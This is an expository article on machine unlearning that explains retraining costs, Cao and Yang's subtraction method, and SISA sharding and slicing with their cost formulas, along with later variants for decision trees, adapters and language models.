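# Machine unlearning by approximate retraining on the retained data: sharding, influence updates and the corruption they leave in place

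## What unlearning tries to reproduce, and what retraining costs

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training examples from a trained machine-learning model. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) to reduce a loss, which measures the model's error on the training examples. Every example shifts the weights a little. Unlearning is needed because deleting an example from the database later does not reverse that shift.

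*Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, the 2015 paper by Cao and Yang that gave the field its name, describes a member of their laboratory who lent a laptop to a friend. The friend searched for the television show *Jeopardy!*, and the owner's phone kept offering news about the show even after the owner deleted the search from the history. Cao and Yang also cite a more harmful case, in which researchers attacked LibraryThing, a book-cataloguing service, and used its recommendations to infer six purchases per user, with 90% accuracy, for over a million users.

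Papers on unlearning divide the *training set*, which is everything the model learned from, into two parts. The *forget set* is the data whose influence the owner wants to remove, and the *retain set* is the rest.

### The retrained model as the standard

Most of the field judges unlearning by comparing the result with a model that was never trained on the forget set. A developer can produce this *retrained model* by training from scratch on the retain set with the same algorithm and settings. The forget set has no influence on this model, except through whatever trace the data left in the choice of those settings. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024) describe matching the retrained model as the standard aim in their survey, *Machine Unlearning*.

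Agreement cannot mean identical weights, because training is random. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a method of retraining only part of a system, lists the causes for neural networks. The weights start at random values. The algorithm draws small batches of examples, perhaps 32 at a time, in an order that changes with every pass through the data, and parallel threads may finish their work in an unpredictable sequence. Each update starts from the weights that the previous one left, so an early difference carries through the rest of training. A developer who trains twice on the same data gets two different models, both of which may be good, so a difference in weights is not evidence of a difference in data.

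The data and the algorithm determine a distribution of models, meaning how often each one would come out over many training runs. Under the definition that Bourtoule and colleagues use, training on everything and then unlearning must yield the same distribution as training without the forget set. Inspecting a single unlearned model therefore can't establish that this standard is met, just as one throw can't show that a die is fair. The guarantee is about the procedure, so Bourtoule and colleagues offer as evidence a training algorithm that makes the two distributions identical if the developer implements it correctly.

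*Exact unlearning* is any procedure that fully meets this standard, as retraining from scratch trivially does. *Approximate unlearning* aims only to land close to the retrained model, and the measure of closeness may compare weights or behaviour. *Certified unlearning* is approximate unlearning with a proven bound on how well anyone could tell its output from a retrained model. *Descent-to-Delete* (2020), a paper on gradient-based deletion, credits Ginart and colleagues (2019) with the first definition of this statistical kind for randomized algorithms. The certified methods that Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) review in *SoK* typically correct the weights with a Newton update, a step computed from the curvature of the loss, and combine it with further training under added noise. Approximate methods without such a bound are supported only by experiments.

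The bound takes its form from differential privacy, a way of training that limits from the outset how much any one example can change the model. Bourtoule and colleagues argue that such training does not make unlearning unnecessary, because the limit is small but never zero, and with a limit of zero the model would learn nothing.

### What a retraining costs

Retraining is often the right choice for a small model, but the time it takes depends on the size of the retain set and hardly at all on the size of the forget set. Bourtoule and colleagues timed training on growing portions of two datasets, Purchase (shopping records) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and found the time proportional to the number of examples processed. Removing one example out of a million therefore takes 99.9999% as long as the original run, and removing another a week later takes nearly as long again.

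Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, gives a median estimate of $490 million for training Grok 4, a flagship language model that xAI released in 2025. Epoch AI made this estimate from outside the company, using the depreciation of the chips over the training run and the price of electricity. Newer flagship models probably cost more, since Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year.

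However, a developer who retrains without the forget set already knows how to train the model, so they pay only for the final training run and not for the rest of development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs of released models accounted for between about 10% and 23% of such spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to expenses such as experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

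Retraining takes time as well as money. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes leading models that trained on tens of trillions of tokens (fragments of words) for more than 100 days, and deletion requests can arrive much faster than a model can be retrained. Lehigh Engineering's *New cybersecurity thinking, and a few well-placed calculations* recounts that Google had received more than a quarter of a million removal requests by July 2015, after the European Union's highest court recognised a "right to be forgotten" in 2014. Those requests concerned search results, not training data, but they give an idea of the volume. A developer can collect requests and retrain once for the whole batch, but the old model, with the unwanted influence still in it, stays in service while the batch fills up and the new run finishes.

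### Deletion by subtraction

Cao and Yang found a way around this cost for a class of simpler algorithms. Some learning algorithms never need to look at individual examples, only at totals over the data. Write $g_k$ for a function that turns an example $x_i$ with label $\ell_i$ into a number, and suppose that the model depends on the data only through the sums

$$G_k=\sum_i g_k(x_i,\ell_i), \qquad k=1,\dots,m.$$

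The developer saves these sums with the model. To forget example $p$, the developer subtracts $g_k(x_p,\ell_p)$ from each $G_k$ and recomputes the model from the new totals. The result is exact because subtracting an example's contribution from a total gives the same number as never having added it.

Removing a training example from naive Bayes, a simple classifier, takes little work. To sort email, the model needs counts such as the number of spam messages and how many of them contain a given word. Suppose that 400 training messages are spam and 120 of them contain "prize". The model estimates the chance that a spam message contains the word as 120/400, or 0.300. If the forget set is one of those 120 messages, subtracting 1 from each count gives the new estimate, 119/399 or about 0.298, without rereading the remaining messages.

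Unlearning can be much faster than retraining. Cao and Yang tested a reimplementation of Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, that took 26 hours to retrain and 987 milliseconds to unlearn. The gain was smaller for LensKit, a recommendation system, which took just under five minutes to retrain and 45 seconds to unlearn.

Neural networks break the scheme, and the reason lies in how they learn. *From Adaptive Query Release to Machine Unlearning* (2023) treats each step of gradient descent, the basic algorithm behind their training, as a query for an average over the data. With $w_t$ for the weights after $t$ steps, $z_i$ for an example, $\nabla\ell$ for the gradient of the loss (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and $\eta$ for the step size,

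$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla\ell(w_t;z_i).$$

This too is a sum over examples, but subtracting the forgotten example's gradient from a stored total works only at the first step. There, the developer removes the gradient, divides by $n-1$ instead of $n$, and gets slightly different weights $w_1$. The total stored for the second step consists of gradients evaluated at the *old* $w_1$, so every term in it is out of date, including those for the retained examples. To correct them, the developer must recompute the gradients of all the retained examples at this step and every later one, which amounts to retraining.

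Cao and Yang recognized the problem and called such algorithms adaptive, because later queries depend on earlier answers. They started from the finished model, subtracted what they could of the deleted data's contribution, and resumed training on the retain set until the model converged again. For PJScan, a detector of malicious PDF files, resuming took 2.4 iterations on average, compared with 42 for retraining. PJScan's algorithm has only one solution, so resuming and retraining produce the same model.

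When an algorithm has many possible end points, Cao and Yang count the result as complete if some retraining could have begun from the state at which they resumed. This condition is weak for a neural network because a random initialisation could in principle match the old network's weights but in practice never will. The condition can therefore hold even when the distribution of resumed models is very different from that of retrained ones. Bourtoule and colleagues object on related grounds that the method's error is bounded only if the algorithm makes few queries, and deep networks make many.

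### Deletion requests and bad data

People want unlearning for two different reasons. One is to meet a deletion request, in which a person invokes a privacy law such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and asks a company to erase their records. Those records are the forget set, and the company knows exactly which they are. Retraining on the rest fully satisfies the request, even if it makes the model worse.

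The other reason is that some of the data is wrong. It may be mislabelled, or an attacker may have planted it. Cao and Yang cite a study of crowdsourced spam labelling in which mislabelling just 3% of the training data significantly degraded detection. Here the owner wants the model that clean data would have produced, but the forget set contains only the bad examples that somebody has found. Bourtoule and colleagues leave poisoning out of their study because they consider their guarantee far stricter than a defence against poisoning would need. That is fair when the forget set holds all of the poison. Otherwise, the retrained model can meet the guarantee and still learn from the poison that remains.

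### A dispute over the word

Work on large language models uses the term much more broadly. Researchers now say "unlearning" when they stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb, or from discussing a particular author, whether or not they can identify any training examples behind the behaviour. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, that the field should keep "machine unlearning" for methods that start from a precisely specified forget set and are judged against the retrained model. They propose other names for the rest, such as suppression, editing, obfuscation or alignment, depending on what the method does.

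They think the loose usage does practical harm. Suppose a developer trained a model on worked mathematical solutions without permission and must now unlearn them. A model that refuses the questions in that dataset would pass many current tests, but the unauthorised data might still make it better at mathematics in general than a retrained model. Scores based on failure to answer can even rank methods in the wrong order. ROUGE, a common one, measures how far a model's words overlap with a reference answer. Blanket refusal pushes the score towards zero, whereas a retrained model may well score above zero, because it can make a reasonable guess or because the same fact also appears in the retain set.

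Yoon and colleagues accept that retraining a frontier model just for comparison is often infeasible, but argue that this does not change the goal. They say researchers should name the best substitute they have, such as a smaller retraining study or a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from before the forget set entered training, and state what it leaves out. This works as a defence of the definition, but claims about the largest models still rest on substitutes whose own distance from the true retrained model is unknown. Yoon and colleagues also concede that keeping "unlearning" as an umbrella term and adding qualifiers could work, provided that each qualifier comes with its own guarantee and baseline.

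Some critics also doubt that the retrained model is what people want. Yoon and colleagues answer that anyone who wants something else has a different goal and should give it a different name. Taken literally, their rule also excludes from unlearning the repair of a model when only some of its corrupted data has been identified, because a successful repair must produce a model that differs from the retrained one.

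Methods meant to reproduce the retrained model without a full retraining can still use the retain set. One approach arranges training in advance so that each example reaches only one component of the system, then retrains only that component to remove the example. Another measures the curvature of the loss on the retained examples around the finished model's weights and uses it to estimate what the weights would have been without the forget set. The simplest, like Cao and Yang's resumed training, keeps the old weights and trains further on the retain set, relying on the forget set's influence to fade.

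## Sharding and slicing: retraining only part of an ensemble

Bourtoule and colleagues developed a general method from the idea of confining each training example to one component. They called it SISA, for Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated training, and posted it in 2019 and published it in 2021. Researchers still compare newer methods with it, and *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (Tavory, Gade and colleagues, 2026) calls it the standard exact baseline. Unlike Cao and Yang's subtraction of totals, SISA works with neural networks, but the developer has to adopt it before training begins.

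### How SISA trains a model

The developer shuffles the training set and splits it into $S$ *shards* of roughly equal size, with each example in exactly one shard. The developer then trains a separate model on each shard. These models form an *ensemble*, a group of models whose predictions the developer combines into one answer.

Large training runs often split data between machines too, but the machines exchange gradients so that they all update a single model. SISA doesn't allow this exchange, because a gradient computed on one shard would carry information about that shard's examples into the other models. Deleting one of those examples later would then require retraining those models as well.

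The developer also splits each shard into $R$ *slices* and adds them to the training data one at a time. The model starts from random weights and trains on slice 1 for some number of epochs (passes through the data). The developer then saves the weights, adds slice 2, and continues training on slices 1 and 2 together, repeating this process until the model has trained on the whole shard. Each saved checkpoint is influenced only by the slices added before it was saved.

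To classify a new input, the developer aggregates the predictions of all $S$ models. The simplest rule is a majority vote, which ignores how confident each model was. Suppose two models assign a picture a 51% probability of being a cat and 49% of being a dog, while a third assigns "dog" 95%. The majority vote is "cat", but averaging the probabilities gives "dog", at 64%. Averaging made little difference on the easy datasets that Bourtoule and colleagues tried, but it helped on the hard ones.

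The aggregation rule shouldn't learn from the training data, because it would then need unlearning too. Bourtoule and colleagues considered a controller model that learns which member to rely on for each input, but they judged the modest gain in accuracy not worth the extra retraining. Other tasks need different aggregation rules. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) applies SISA to models that estimate the answers to database queries. For sums and counts, the ensemble adds up its members' estimates, since each member has learned from a different part of the data.

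### What happens when a request arrives

The developer keeps a record of where each example went. Suppose that an ensemble has 20 shards with four slices each, and that somebody asks for the deletion of an example in slice 3 of shard 7. The developer then:

1. removes the example from slice 3;
2. discards the checkpoints saved after slices 3 and 4, which contain its influence;
3. loads the checkpoint saved after slice 2;
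4. repeats the last two stages of training without the example, saving new checkpoints along the way;
5. puts the resulting model into the ensemble in place of the old one.

The other 19 models stay as they are. If the example had been in slice 1, no checkpoint would predate it, and shard 7's model would have to be retrained from random weights. When a batch of requests affects several slices of one shard, training resumes from the point before the earliest of them was added. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) gives pseudocode for this procedure.

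Discarding the old checkpoints matters because retraining for a later deletion might otherwise resume from one of them and bring back the example's influence. *MobText-SISA* (2025), an adaptation for records of people's movements, explicitly includes this step in its deletion procedure.

The developer can also take the affected model out of service at once and use the others while it is retrained. Tavory and colleagues point out that the ensemble temporarily loses $1/S$ of its data this way. But the unwanted influence need not stay in use until retraining finishes, whereas it would with a single model that has no replacement.

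Sharding works with any learning algorithm, but slicing needs one that can continue training from its current state when new data arrives. Neural networks can do this, but an ordinary decision tree can't, because new data may change which question belongs at the top of the tree. The developer then has to rebuild everything below it.

### Why the result is exact

After the deletion, nothing in the ensemble depends on the deleted example. The models for the other shards never trained on it, the checkpoint was saved before the example's slice entered training, and the repeated stages ran without it. The ensemble has the same distribution as one produced by SISA training on the retain set, which is the standard Bourtoule and colleagues set for unlearning.

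The argument requires that the deleted example had no effect on where the retained examples were placed, which is true if placement is random. The argument also requires that people choose what to delete without regard to the models they have seen, though some later sharding methods do not need this assumption.

The retrained model in this comparison is another SISA ensemble, not a single network trained on the whole retain set, so exactness doesn't mean that the ensemble performs as well as an ordinary network would. Exactness also applies only to the forget set, so a poisoned example that nobody has found stays in its shard.

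*IDSISA* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two senses of exactness. A model is *causally exact* if no deleted example, and nothing derived from one, entered the computation that produced its weights. It is *distributionally exact* if its distribution matches the one retraining would produce. Ordinary SISA is both. The researchers claim only causal exactness for their variant, IDSISA, because a model being retrained also learns from the averaged predictions of the unaffected models to recover some accuracy.

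If a later deletion request affects a model whose predictions were used to train others, those other models may still carry the influence of the deleted data. S K and colleagues prove that the developer can restore the guarantee by retraining every model that the influence could have reached, directly or through other models. Ordinary SISA avoids this problem because it trains each model in isolation.

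Mercuri and colleagues note that even with exact unlearning, an attacker with access to the model both before and after a deletion may be able to infer something about the deleted data from the difference. Users also can't confirm from the outside that a company has carried out the procedure. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest that regulators could audit the code, which would be enough if the company runs the code it shows them.

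### What sharding saves

Bourtoule and colleagues measure retraining effort by the number of examples the developer must train on again, since training time is proportional to that number. If $N$ examples are divided equally among $S$ shards, a request to delete one example affects only one shard, so the developer retrains on $N/S-1$ examples instead of the $N-1$ needed for full retraining. With 20 shards, retraining is about 20 times faster.

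If the developer handles requests one after another, each costs slightly less than the last because the shards shrink. The expected total is

$$\mathbb{E}[C_{\text{sequential}}]=\left(\frac{N}{S}+\frac{1}{2S}-1\right)K-\frac{K^2}{2S}.$$

This is close to $KN/S$ when the deletions are few compared with the data. Twenty requests on 20 shards thus take about as much computation as one full retraining. That is 20 times less than retraining the whole model after every request, but it saves nothing over collecting the requests and retraining everything once.

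SISA can also process requests in a batch, retraining each affected shard only once. One request misses a particular shard with probability $1-1/S$, so all $K$ requests miss it with probability $(1-1/S)^K$. The expected number of affected shards is therefore $S\left(1-(1-1/S)^K\right)$. Each shard began with $N/S$ examples, and the $K$ deleted examples drop out, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[C_{\text{batch}}]=N\left(1-\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)^K\right)-K.$$

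For a million examples in 20 shards, the formula gives these costs:

| Requests in the batch | Expected shards to retrain | Expected examples to retrain | Share of full retraining |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.0 | 49,999 | 5% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 641,494 | 64% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 953,870 | 95% |

Twenty requests don't hit all 20 shards, because some land in the same shard, but after 60 requests only about one shard is left untouched. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore put the useful limit at about $K=3S$, where $K$ is the number of requests and $S$ the number of shards. The factor of 3 hardly depends on $S$, since the expected fraction of untouched shards after $3S$ requests, $(1-1/S)^{3S}$, is close to $e^{-3}$, or 5%, for any fairly large $S$.

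Bourtoule and colleagues also argue that real request rates are low enough for SISA to help. They cite work from Google suggesting a rate of about one request per million records, and their experiments show a clear gain even at 30 per million. But the share of work SISA saves depends almost entirely on $K$ and $S$. At the cited rate, a dataset of a billion records would produce a thousand requests, and processing them in one batch would mean retraining all the shards if there were only 20. The developer would have to process smaller batches or use the extra data to create more shards. With 1,000 shards of a million records each, the same batch would require about 63% of the work of full retraining.

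### What slicing saves

Slicing only modestly reduces the computation needed to retrain an affected shard. Later stages take longer than earlier ones because they train on more data. With four slices and the same number of epochs at each stage, the stages take 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the work. Deleting an example from slice 4 means repeating only the last stage, which takes 40% of the work of retraining the whole shard. For slices 3, 2 and 1, the figure rises to 70%, 90% and 100%, so the average is 75%.

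For the general formula, let $D=N/S$ be the size of the shard and $e'$ the number of epochs that the model would need without slicing. Bourtoule and colleagues give each stage $2e'/(R+1)$ epochs, which keeps the total amount of training the same as without slices. If the deleted example is in slice $r$, stages $r$ to $R$ must run again, at a cost of

$$C_r=\sum_{j=r}^{R}\frac{2e'}{R+1}\cdot\frac{jD}{R}=e'D\left(1-\frac{r(r-1)}{R(R+1)}\right).$$

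Averaging over all slices gives

$$\mathbb{E}[C]=e'D\left(\frac{2}{3}+\frac{1}{3R}\right).$$

With one slice, every deletion requires retraining the whole shard. As the number of slices grows, the average retraining time approaches two thirds of the time for the whole shard, so slicing makes retraining at most 1.5 times faster on average. The limit exists because every deletion repeats the final stages, which take the longest. There is little reason to use more than about 20 slices, since 20 slices reduce the average to 68.3% of the full time and 50 reduce it to 67.3%.

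Retraining is fastest when the example is in the last slice. It then takes only $2/(R+1)$ of the computation needed to retrain the shard, and the combined speed-up from sharding and slicing is $(R+1)S/2$. With 20 shards and 50 slices, retraining is 510 times faster. But only one request in 50 falls in the last slice, and the speed-up based on the average computation per request is about 30.

Batches of deletion requests reduce the benefit of slicing further, because training has to resume from before the earliest affected slice. With many slices, a single request leaves an average of one third of the shard's training intact, two requests in the same shard leave a sixth, and three leave a tenth.

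### The original experiments

Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA with 20 shards and 50 slices per shard, deleting about 0.003% of each dataset in one batch. They compared its retraining time with that of a single model retrained on the whole retain set. The datasets included Purchase, SVHN and ImageNet, which contains photographs in a thousand categories.

| Dataset | Examples | Classes | Requests | Speed-up | Loss of accuracy |
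|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Purchase | 250,000 | 2 | 8 | 4.63 | under 2 points |
| SVHN | 604,833 | 10 | 18 | 2.45 | under 2 points |
| ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 1,000 | 39 | 1.36 | 19.45 points (top-5) |

Top-5 accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the true label is among the model's five highest-rated guesses.

The number of requests explains nearly all of the difference between the speed-ups, so they don't show that SISA saves less time on harder tasks. The combined formulas for retraining time with sharding and slicing give speed-ups of about 4.2, 2.2 and 1.4 for 8, 18 and 39 random requests, close to the measured values. Consistent with this, Bourtoule and colleagues measured a speed-up of 8.01 when they deleted only four examples from Mini-ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes.

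Even with so few deletions, accuracy on Mini-ImageNet was 16.7 points lower, so the loss comes from splitting up the data.

### Why small shards make weak models

A model that trains on a twentieth of the data usually makes more mistakes than one that trains on all of it. Combining 20 such models recovers some of the lost accuracy, but not always enough. Bourtoule and colleagues found that accuracy depends heavily on how many examples of each class a shard contains. With 20 shards, each shard holds an average of 6,250 examples per class for Purchase and about 3,000 for SVHN, but only 64 for ImageNet. A large network can easily memorise 64 photographs of a category without learning what the category looks like in general.

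The members of a SISA ensemble are also unusually alike, because Bourtoule and colleagues gave them all the same architecture and settings. Ensembles tend to gain most when their members make different mistakes, so designers often combine different kinds of model. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore warn that aggregation may help less than usual. Tuning each member separately might improve accuracy, but training would take more computation.

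Accuracy suffers even on easy tasks if the shards are small enough. On Purchase, SVHN and MNIST (a dataset of handwritten digits), it fell by more than five points once the number of shards passed 20. This limits how many shards a developer can create to handle more requests. Tavory and colleagues used only five shards in their recent comparisons because they considered that number the most favourable to SISA's accuracy.

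On ImageNet, a single model reached 92.87% top-5 accuracy. Majority voting lowered this by 16.14 points on average, while averaging the members' probabilities lowered it by 11.77 points.

A developer could avoid the ensemble by training one model on one shard and discarding the rest of the data. Deletion would take about $S$ times less compute than with the ensemble, because most requests would concern examples that the model never saw. SISA was consistently more accurate than this single model on the datasets that Bourtoule and colleagues tried, so the extra members improve accuracy even when each is weak.

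Transfer learning, in which a model already trained on a large public dataset is trained further on a new task, narrowed the gap much further. Bourtoule and colleagues started every member from a network trained on ImageNet, so the members did not have to learn basic visual features from a few examples. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes, a SISA ensemble with ten shards was about four points less accurate than a single model that had started from the same network, and less than one point worse on top-5 accuracy.

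When SISA starts from a network pretrained on public data, it can delete only the examples used in the further training. If somebody asks to have a picture removed from the public dataset, the developer has to retrain the starting network and every member built on it. Bourtoule and colleagues criticise a rival method, based on Newton updates, for relying on public data that its guarantee does not cover, but their own use of transfer learning has the same limitation.

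### Storage and prediction costs

A SISA ensemble needs up to $S\times R$ checkpoints. S K and colleagues report about 4.5 gigabytes for ResNet-18, an image network with 11.2 million weights, using ten shards and ten slices. Bourtoule and colleagues argue that storage is cheap compared with computing. They quote Google Cloud prices of $0.026 per gigabyte per month for storage and at least $0.25 per hour for a graphics processor. At that storage price, keeping the ResNet-18 checkpoints would cost about 12 cents a month. Storage costs grow in proportion to the size of the network, so the argument is weaker for models with billions of weights.

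The extra computing for prediction recurs with every input, which must pass through all $S$ models. An ensemble of 20 full-sized networks therefore needs about 20 times as much computing per prediction as one of them. Zhang and colleagues, in their 2026 overview, describe the trade-off that more shards reduce the retraining needed for each deletion but leave the developer with more models to train and maintain. Total training computation need not rise, since training 20 models on a twentieth of the data each takes about as much computing as training one model on all of it. Storage and prediction computing do rise, and these increases may outweigh the saving on retraining for a service that answers many queries and receives few deletion requests.

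### Grouping the examples likely to be deleted

Random placement makes sense when every example is equally likely to be the subject of a deletion request. If some people are much more likely to ask for deletion, a developer can save work by grouping their data together. Bourtoule and colleagues imagine a company operating in three countries with different attitudes to privacy. One country supplies 10% of the data but, at the request rates they assume, about half of the deletion requests.

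Suppose the company has 20 equal shards and puts this country's data into two of them. A batch of 20 requests would then affect about 10 shards on average, compared with about 13 under random placement, because many of the requests fall on the same two shards.

The algorithm that Bourtoule and colleagues propose sorts the examples by their probability of deletion and fills each shard until its expected number of deletion requests reaches a fixed limit. Data that is likely to be deleted therefore ends up in small shards, which take less compute to retrain, and the rest in large ones. In the three-country scenario on SVHN, the algorithm produced 19 shards and an accuracy of 94.4%, compared with 95.7% for uniform sharding. Majority voting suits such an ensemble poorly, because it gives a model trained on a small shard the same vote as one trained on a large shard.

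Bourtoule and colleagues report that this algorithm also reduced the expected number of examples to retrain on, but it is hard to see why. The algorithm is designed to make every shard equally likely to receive the next request, so the expected number for that request is the average shard size, $N/S$, the same as with random placement. The same holds for batches, so there should be no reduction when the number of shards is equal. The reported gain may come from another difference between the two set-ups. To reduce retraining on average, a developer would have to make some shards more likely to receive requests than others, as in the example with two shards for one country.

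*To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes placing the examples most likely to be deleted in the last slices, where deletion repeats the least training. With 50 slices, removing an example from the last one takes only 4% as much training as retraining the whole shard. A developer who can predict deletion requests well could therefore get much closer to this best case than to the average of two thirds.

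Grouping people by how likely they are to request deletion can also mean grouping them by wealth, education or nationality, and Bourtoule and colleagues warn that this may make predictions less fair. Zhang, Pan and colleagues tested SISA's fairness with a small neural network on three datasets about income, bank customers and criminal reoffending. SISA gave fairer results than both ordinary retraining and an approximate method when deletions fell unevenly across the population, but fairness hardly changed when deletions were uniform.

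A single request can also cover many related examples, such as all the pictures of one kind of object. S K and colleagues report that typical requests in their tests affected eight or nine of ten random shards. Grouping examples by similarity and by their estimated influence on the model reduced this to between two and five. Yet unlearning time changed by only −6.7% to +6.4% relative to ordinary SISA, depending on the network, so affecting fewer shards saved little or no time. They also used a model trained on the whole dataset to group the examples, so a deleted example may have influenced which shards the retained ones were assigned to. They describe a differentially private version of the grouping step that would limit this influence, but they did not use it in their experiments.

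## Later sharding methods, from decision trees to language models

SISA cannot slice decision trees, models trained on its small shards are weak, and every prediction requires running the whole ensemble. Its guarantee assumes that people choose deletions without looking at the models. Later researchers have mostly kept the basic design and changed the part that caused one of these problems.

### Decision trees that rebuild one branch

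A decision tree classifies an input through a series of tests, each comparing one attribute with a threshold. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees. *Machine Unlearning for Random Forests* (Brophy and Lowd, 2020) introduced DaRE (data removal-enabled) forests, which store enough information in each tree to show whether a deletion changes any of its tests. Every DaRE tree trains on the whole dataset, which avoids the problems of small shards, but each deletion has to be applied to every tree.

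The training algorithm chooses most questions by a score such as the Gini index, which measures how mixed the labels are after a question has divided the examples. If attribute $a$ and threshold $v$ divide the examples $D$ into a left group $D_\ell$ and a right group $D_r$, and $D_{b,y}$ is the part of group $b$ with label $y$, the score is

$$G(a,v)=\sum_{b\in\{\ell,r\}}\frac{|D_b|}{|D|}\left(1-\sum_y\left(\frac{|D_{b,y}|}{|D_b|}\right)^2\right).$$

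A lower score is better. The score depends only on counts, so the developer can update it by subtraction, as Cao and Yang did for naive Bayes.

Suppose nine emails reach a point in the tree, four of them spam. A question about links puts all four spam messages and one legitimate message on one side, and scores 0.178. A question about capital letters puts three spam messages on one side and leaves the fourth with the five legitimate ones, and scores 0.185. The tree uses the question about links, which has the lower score. If somebody deletes that fourth spam message, the question about capital letters separates the remaining eight emails perfectly and scores 0, against 0.188 for links. The developer then has to change the question and rebuild everything below it, but the rest of the tree stays the same.

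Brophy and Lowd also made deletions faster by considering only a random sample of thresholds for each attribute, and found that between 5 and 25 were enough for accurate predictions. In its top layers, the tree can split the data at random, without regard to the labels. A random split needs replacing only when a deletion leaves one side of it empty. This saves the most work at the top, where changing a split would mean rebuilding nearly the whole tree.

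Brophy and Lowd prove that deletion from a DaRE forest is exact. On 13 real datasets and one synthetic one, it was typically 100 to 10,000 times faster than retraining, with a loss of less than 1% in predictive performance. If a deletion changed the top question of every tree, it would be no faster than retraining. They consider this very unlikely, because different trees choose from different attributes and deleting one example usually doesn't change which question is best.

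### Sharing data between shards

Dukler, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *SAFE*, tried to strengthen the models in an ensemble by letting them train on some of each other's data. They draw a graph of the shards, where an arrow from shard A to shard B means that A's model also trains on B's data. This improves A's model, but the developer has to retrain both models after a deletion from B.

How much data the developer has to revisit after a deletion depends on the shape of the graph. If each shard points to $d$ others at random, a deletion affects about $d$ models, each of which used a different collection of about $d$ shards, so the developer has to revisit on the order of $d^2$ shards. If the shards instead form closed groups of $d$, with arrows between all the members, the affected models all use the same $d$ shards. With 256 shards and groups of eight, the developer revisits 3% of the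 data, whereas random arrows could raise this to about 25%.

A closed group contains the same data as one larger shard, so grouping by itself gains little over using fewer shards. The improvement comes from how Dukler and colleagues chose which examples to group. Uniform sharding gives every shard a few examples of every class, whereas SAFE gives each group more examples of fewer classes, and each model learns only to distinguish the classes in its group. This addresses the shortage of examples per class that hurt SISA on ImageNet. With 256 shards, SAFE was 14% more accurate than uniform sharding for the same amount of retraining per deletion.

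Some data, such as synthetic examples or carefully vetted records, is unlikely ever to draw a deletion request. Every model in the ensemble can train on this data with little increase in the expected amount of retraining, but a single unexpected deletion from it would require retraining them all.

Mahi, Ferdous and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures*, assign each class to a single shard, so that removing a class affects only one model. They also put different classes in successive slices and did not include all the earlier slices when training on a new one, which made the model forget classes it had already learned. Replaying some of the earlier data helped. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, accuracy was 69.7% when they replayed 20% of the earlier data, 73.1% at 30% and 73.9% at 40%. Ordinary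 SISA avoids this forgetting because each stage also trains on all the earlier slices.

### One model for prediction

*Towards Machine Unlearning for Paralinguistic Speech Processing* (Chetia Phukan, Girish and colleagues, 2025) introduces SISA++, which averages the members' weights instead of their predictions to avoid running every member for each prediction. It keeps the separate models for retraining and uses the averaged model to make predictions. Deletion remains exact because the average depends only on the members. Averaging weights can fail badly for neural networks that started from different random weights, because units in the same position in two networks may have learned different functions.

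They tested SISA++ on recognising emotions in recordings of actors. Their best model was 77.69% accurate without sharding. After they removed one speaker's data from a four-shard ensemble, accuracy was 72.36% with SISA and 75.39% with SISA++. However, several of their accuracies for SISA with two speakers removed match, to two decimal places, those for SISA++ with one removed. This looks like a copying error, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

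### Small modules on a frozen base

Keeping and retraining full copies of a large network takes a lot of storage and computation, so later methods often train only *adapters*, small sets of new weights added to a pretrained model whose own weights stay frozen. LoRA, a common kind, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while two thin matrices of width 8 have 65,536 in total, or 0.4% as many. A hundred checkpoints of this adapter would take up less than half the space of one copy of the full matrix.

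SAFE also uses adapters, which work on the output of a frozen image network. Each input passes through the large network only once, however many adapters there are. This removes most of the computation at prediction time that limits ordinary SISA. Dukler and colleagues found that using adapters reduced accuracy negligibly when the frozen network suited the users' data.

*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) presents S³T, which combines adapters with slicing. The developer trains the adapter in the top layer on slice 1, then the one in the next layer down on slices 1 and 2, and so on, keeping the other layers fixed each time. If an example is deleted from slice 3, the first two adapters are unaffected because they were not trained on it. The developer can switch off the later adapters and keep using the model without retraining it immediately.

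A deletion from slice 1 would leave no usable adapters, because every adapter was trained on that slice. S³T therefore trains several copies with the slices in different orders. With four slices, for example, the orders could be 1-2-3-4, 2-3-4-1, 3-4-1-2 and 4-1-2-3. Each slice comes last in one copy, so any single deletion leaves one copy with three of its four adapters. The extra copies require more training and storage, but adapters are small enough to make this practical.

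S³T assumes that deletion requests concern only the data used to train the adapters. Every method with a frozen base has this limit, including SISA when it starts from a pretrained network, but it matters more for language models because most of their training data is used to train the base. A hospital that adapts a public model to its patients' notes could use such a method to remove a patient's data, but the company that trained the base model could not use it to remove a web page.

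### Whether sharding scales to language models

Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, note that sharding research on large language models focuses on further training of a pretrained base, because pretraining involves complex procedures and huge datasets. They add that sharding can't help with a model that has already finished training. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, call SISA-style methods "rarely practical for modern LLMs", citing their specialised training pipelines and extra storage.

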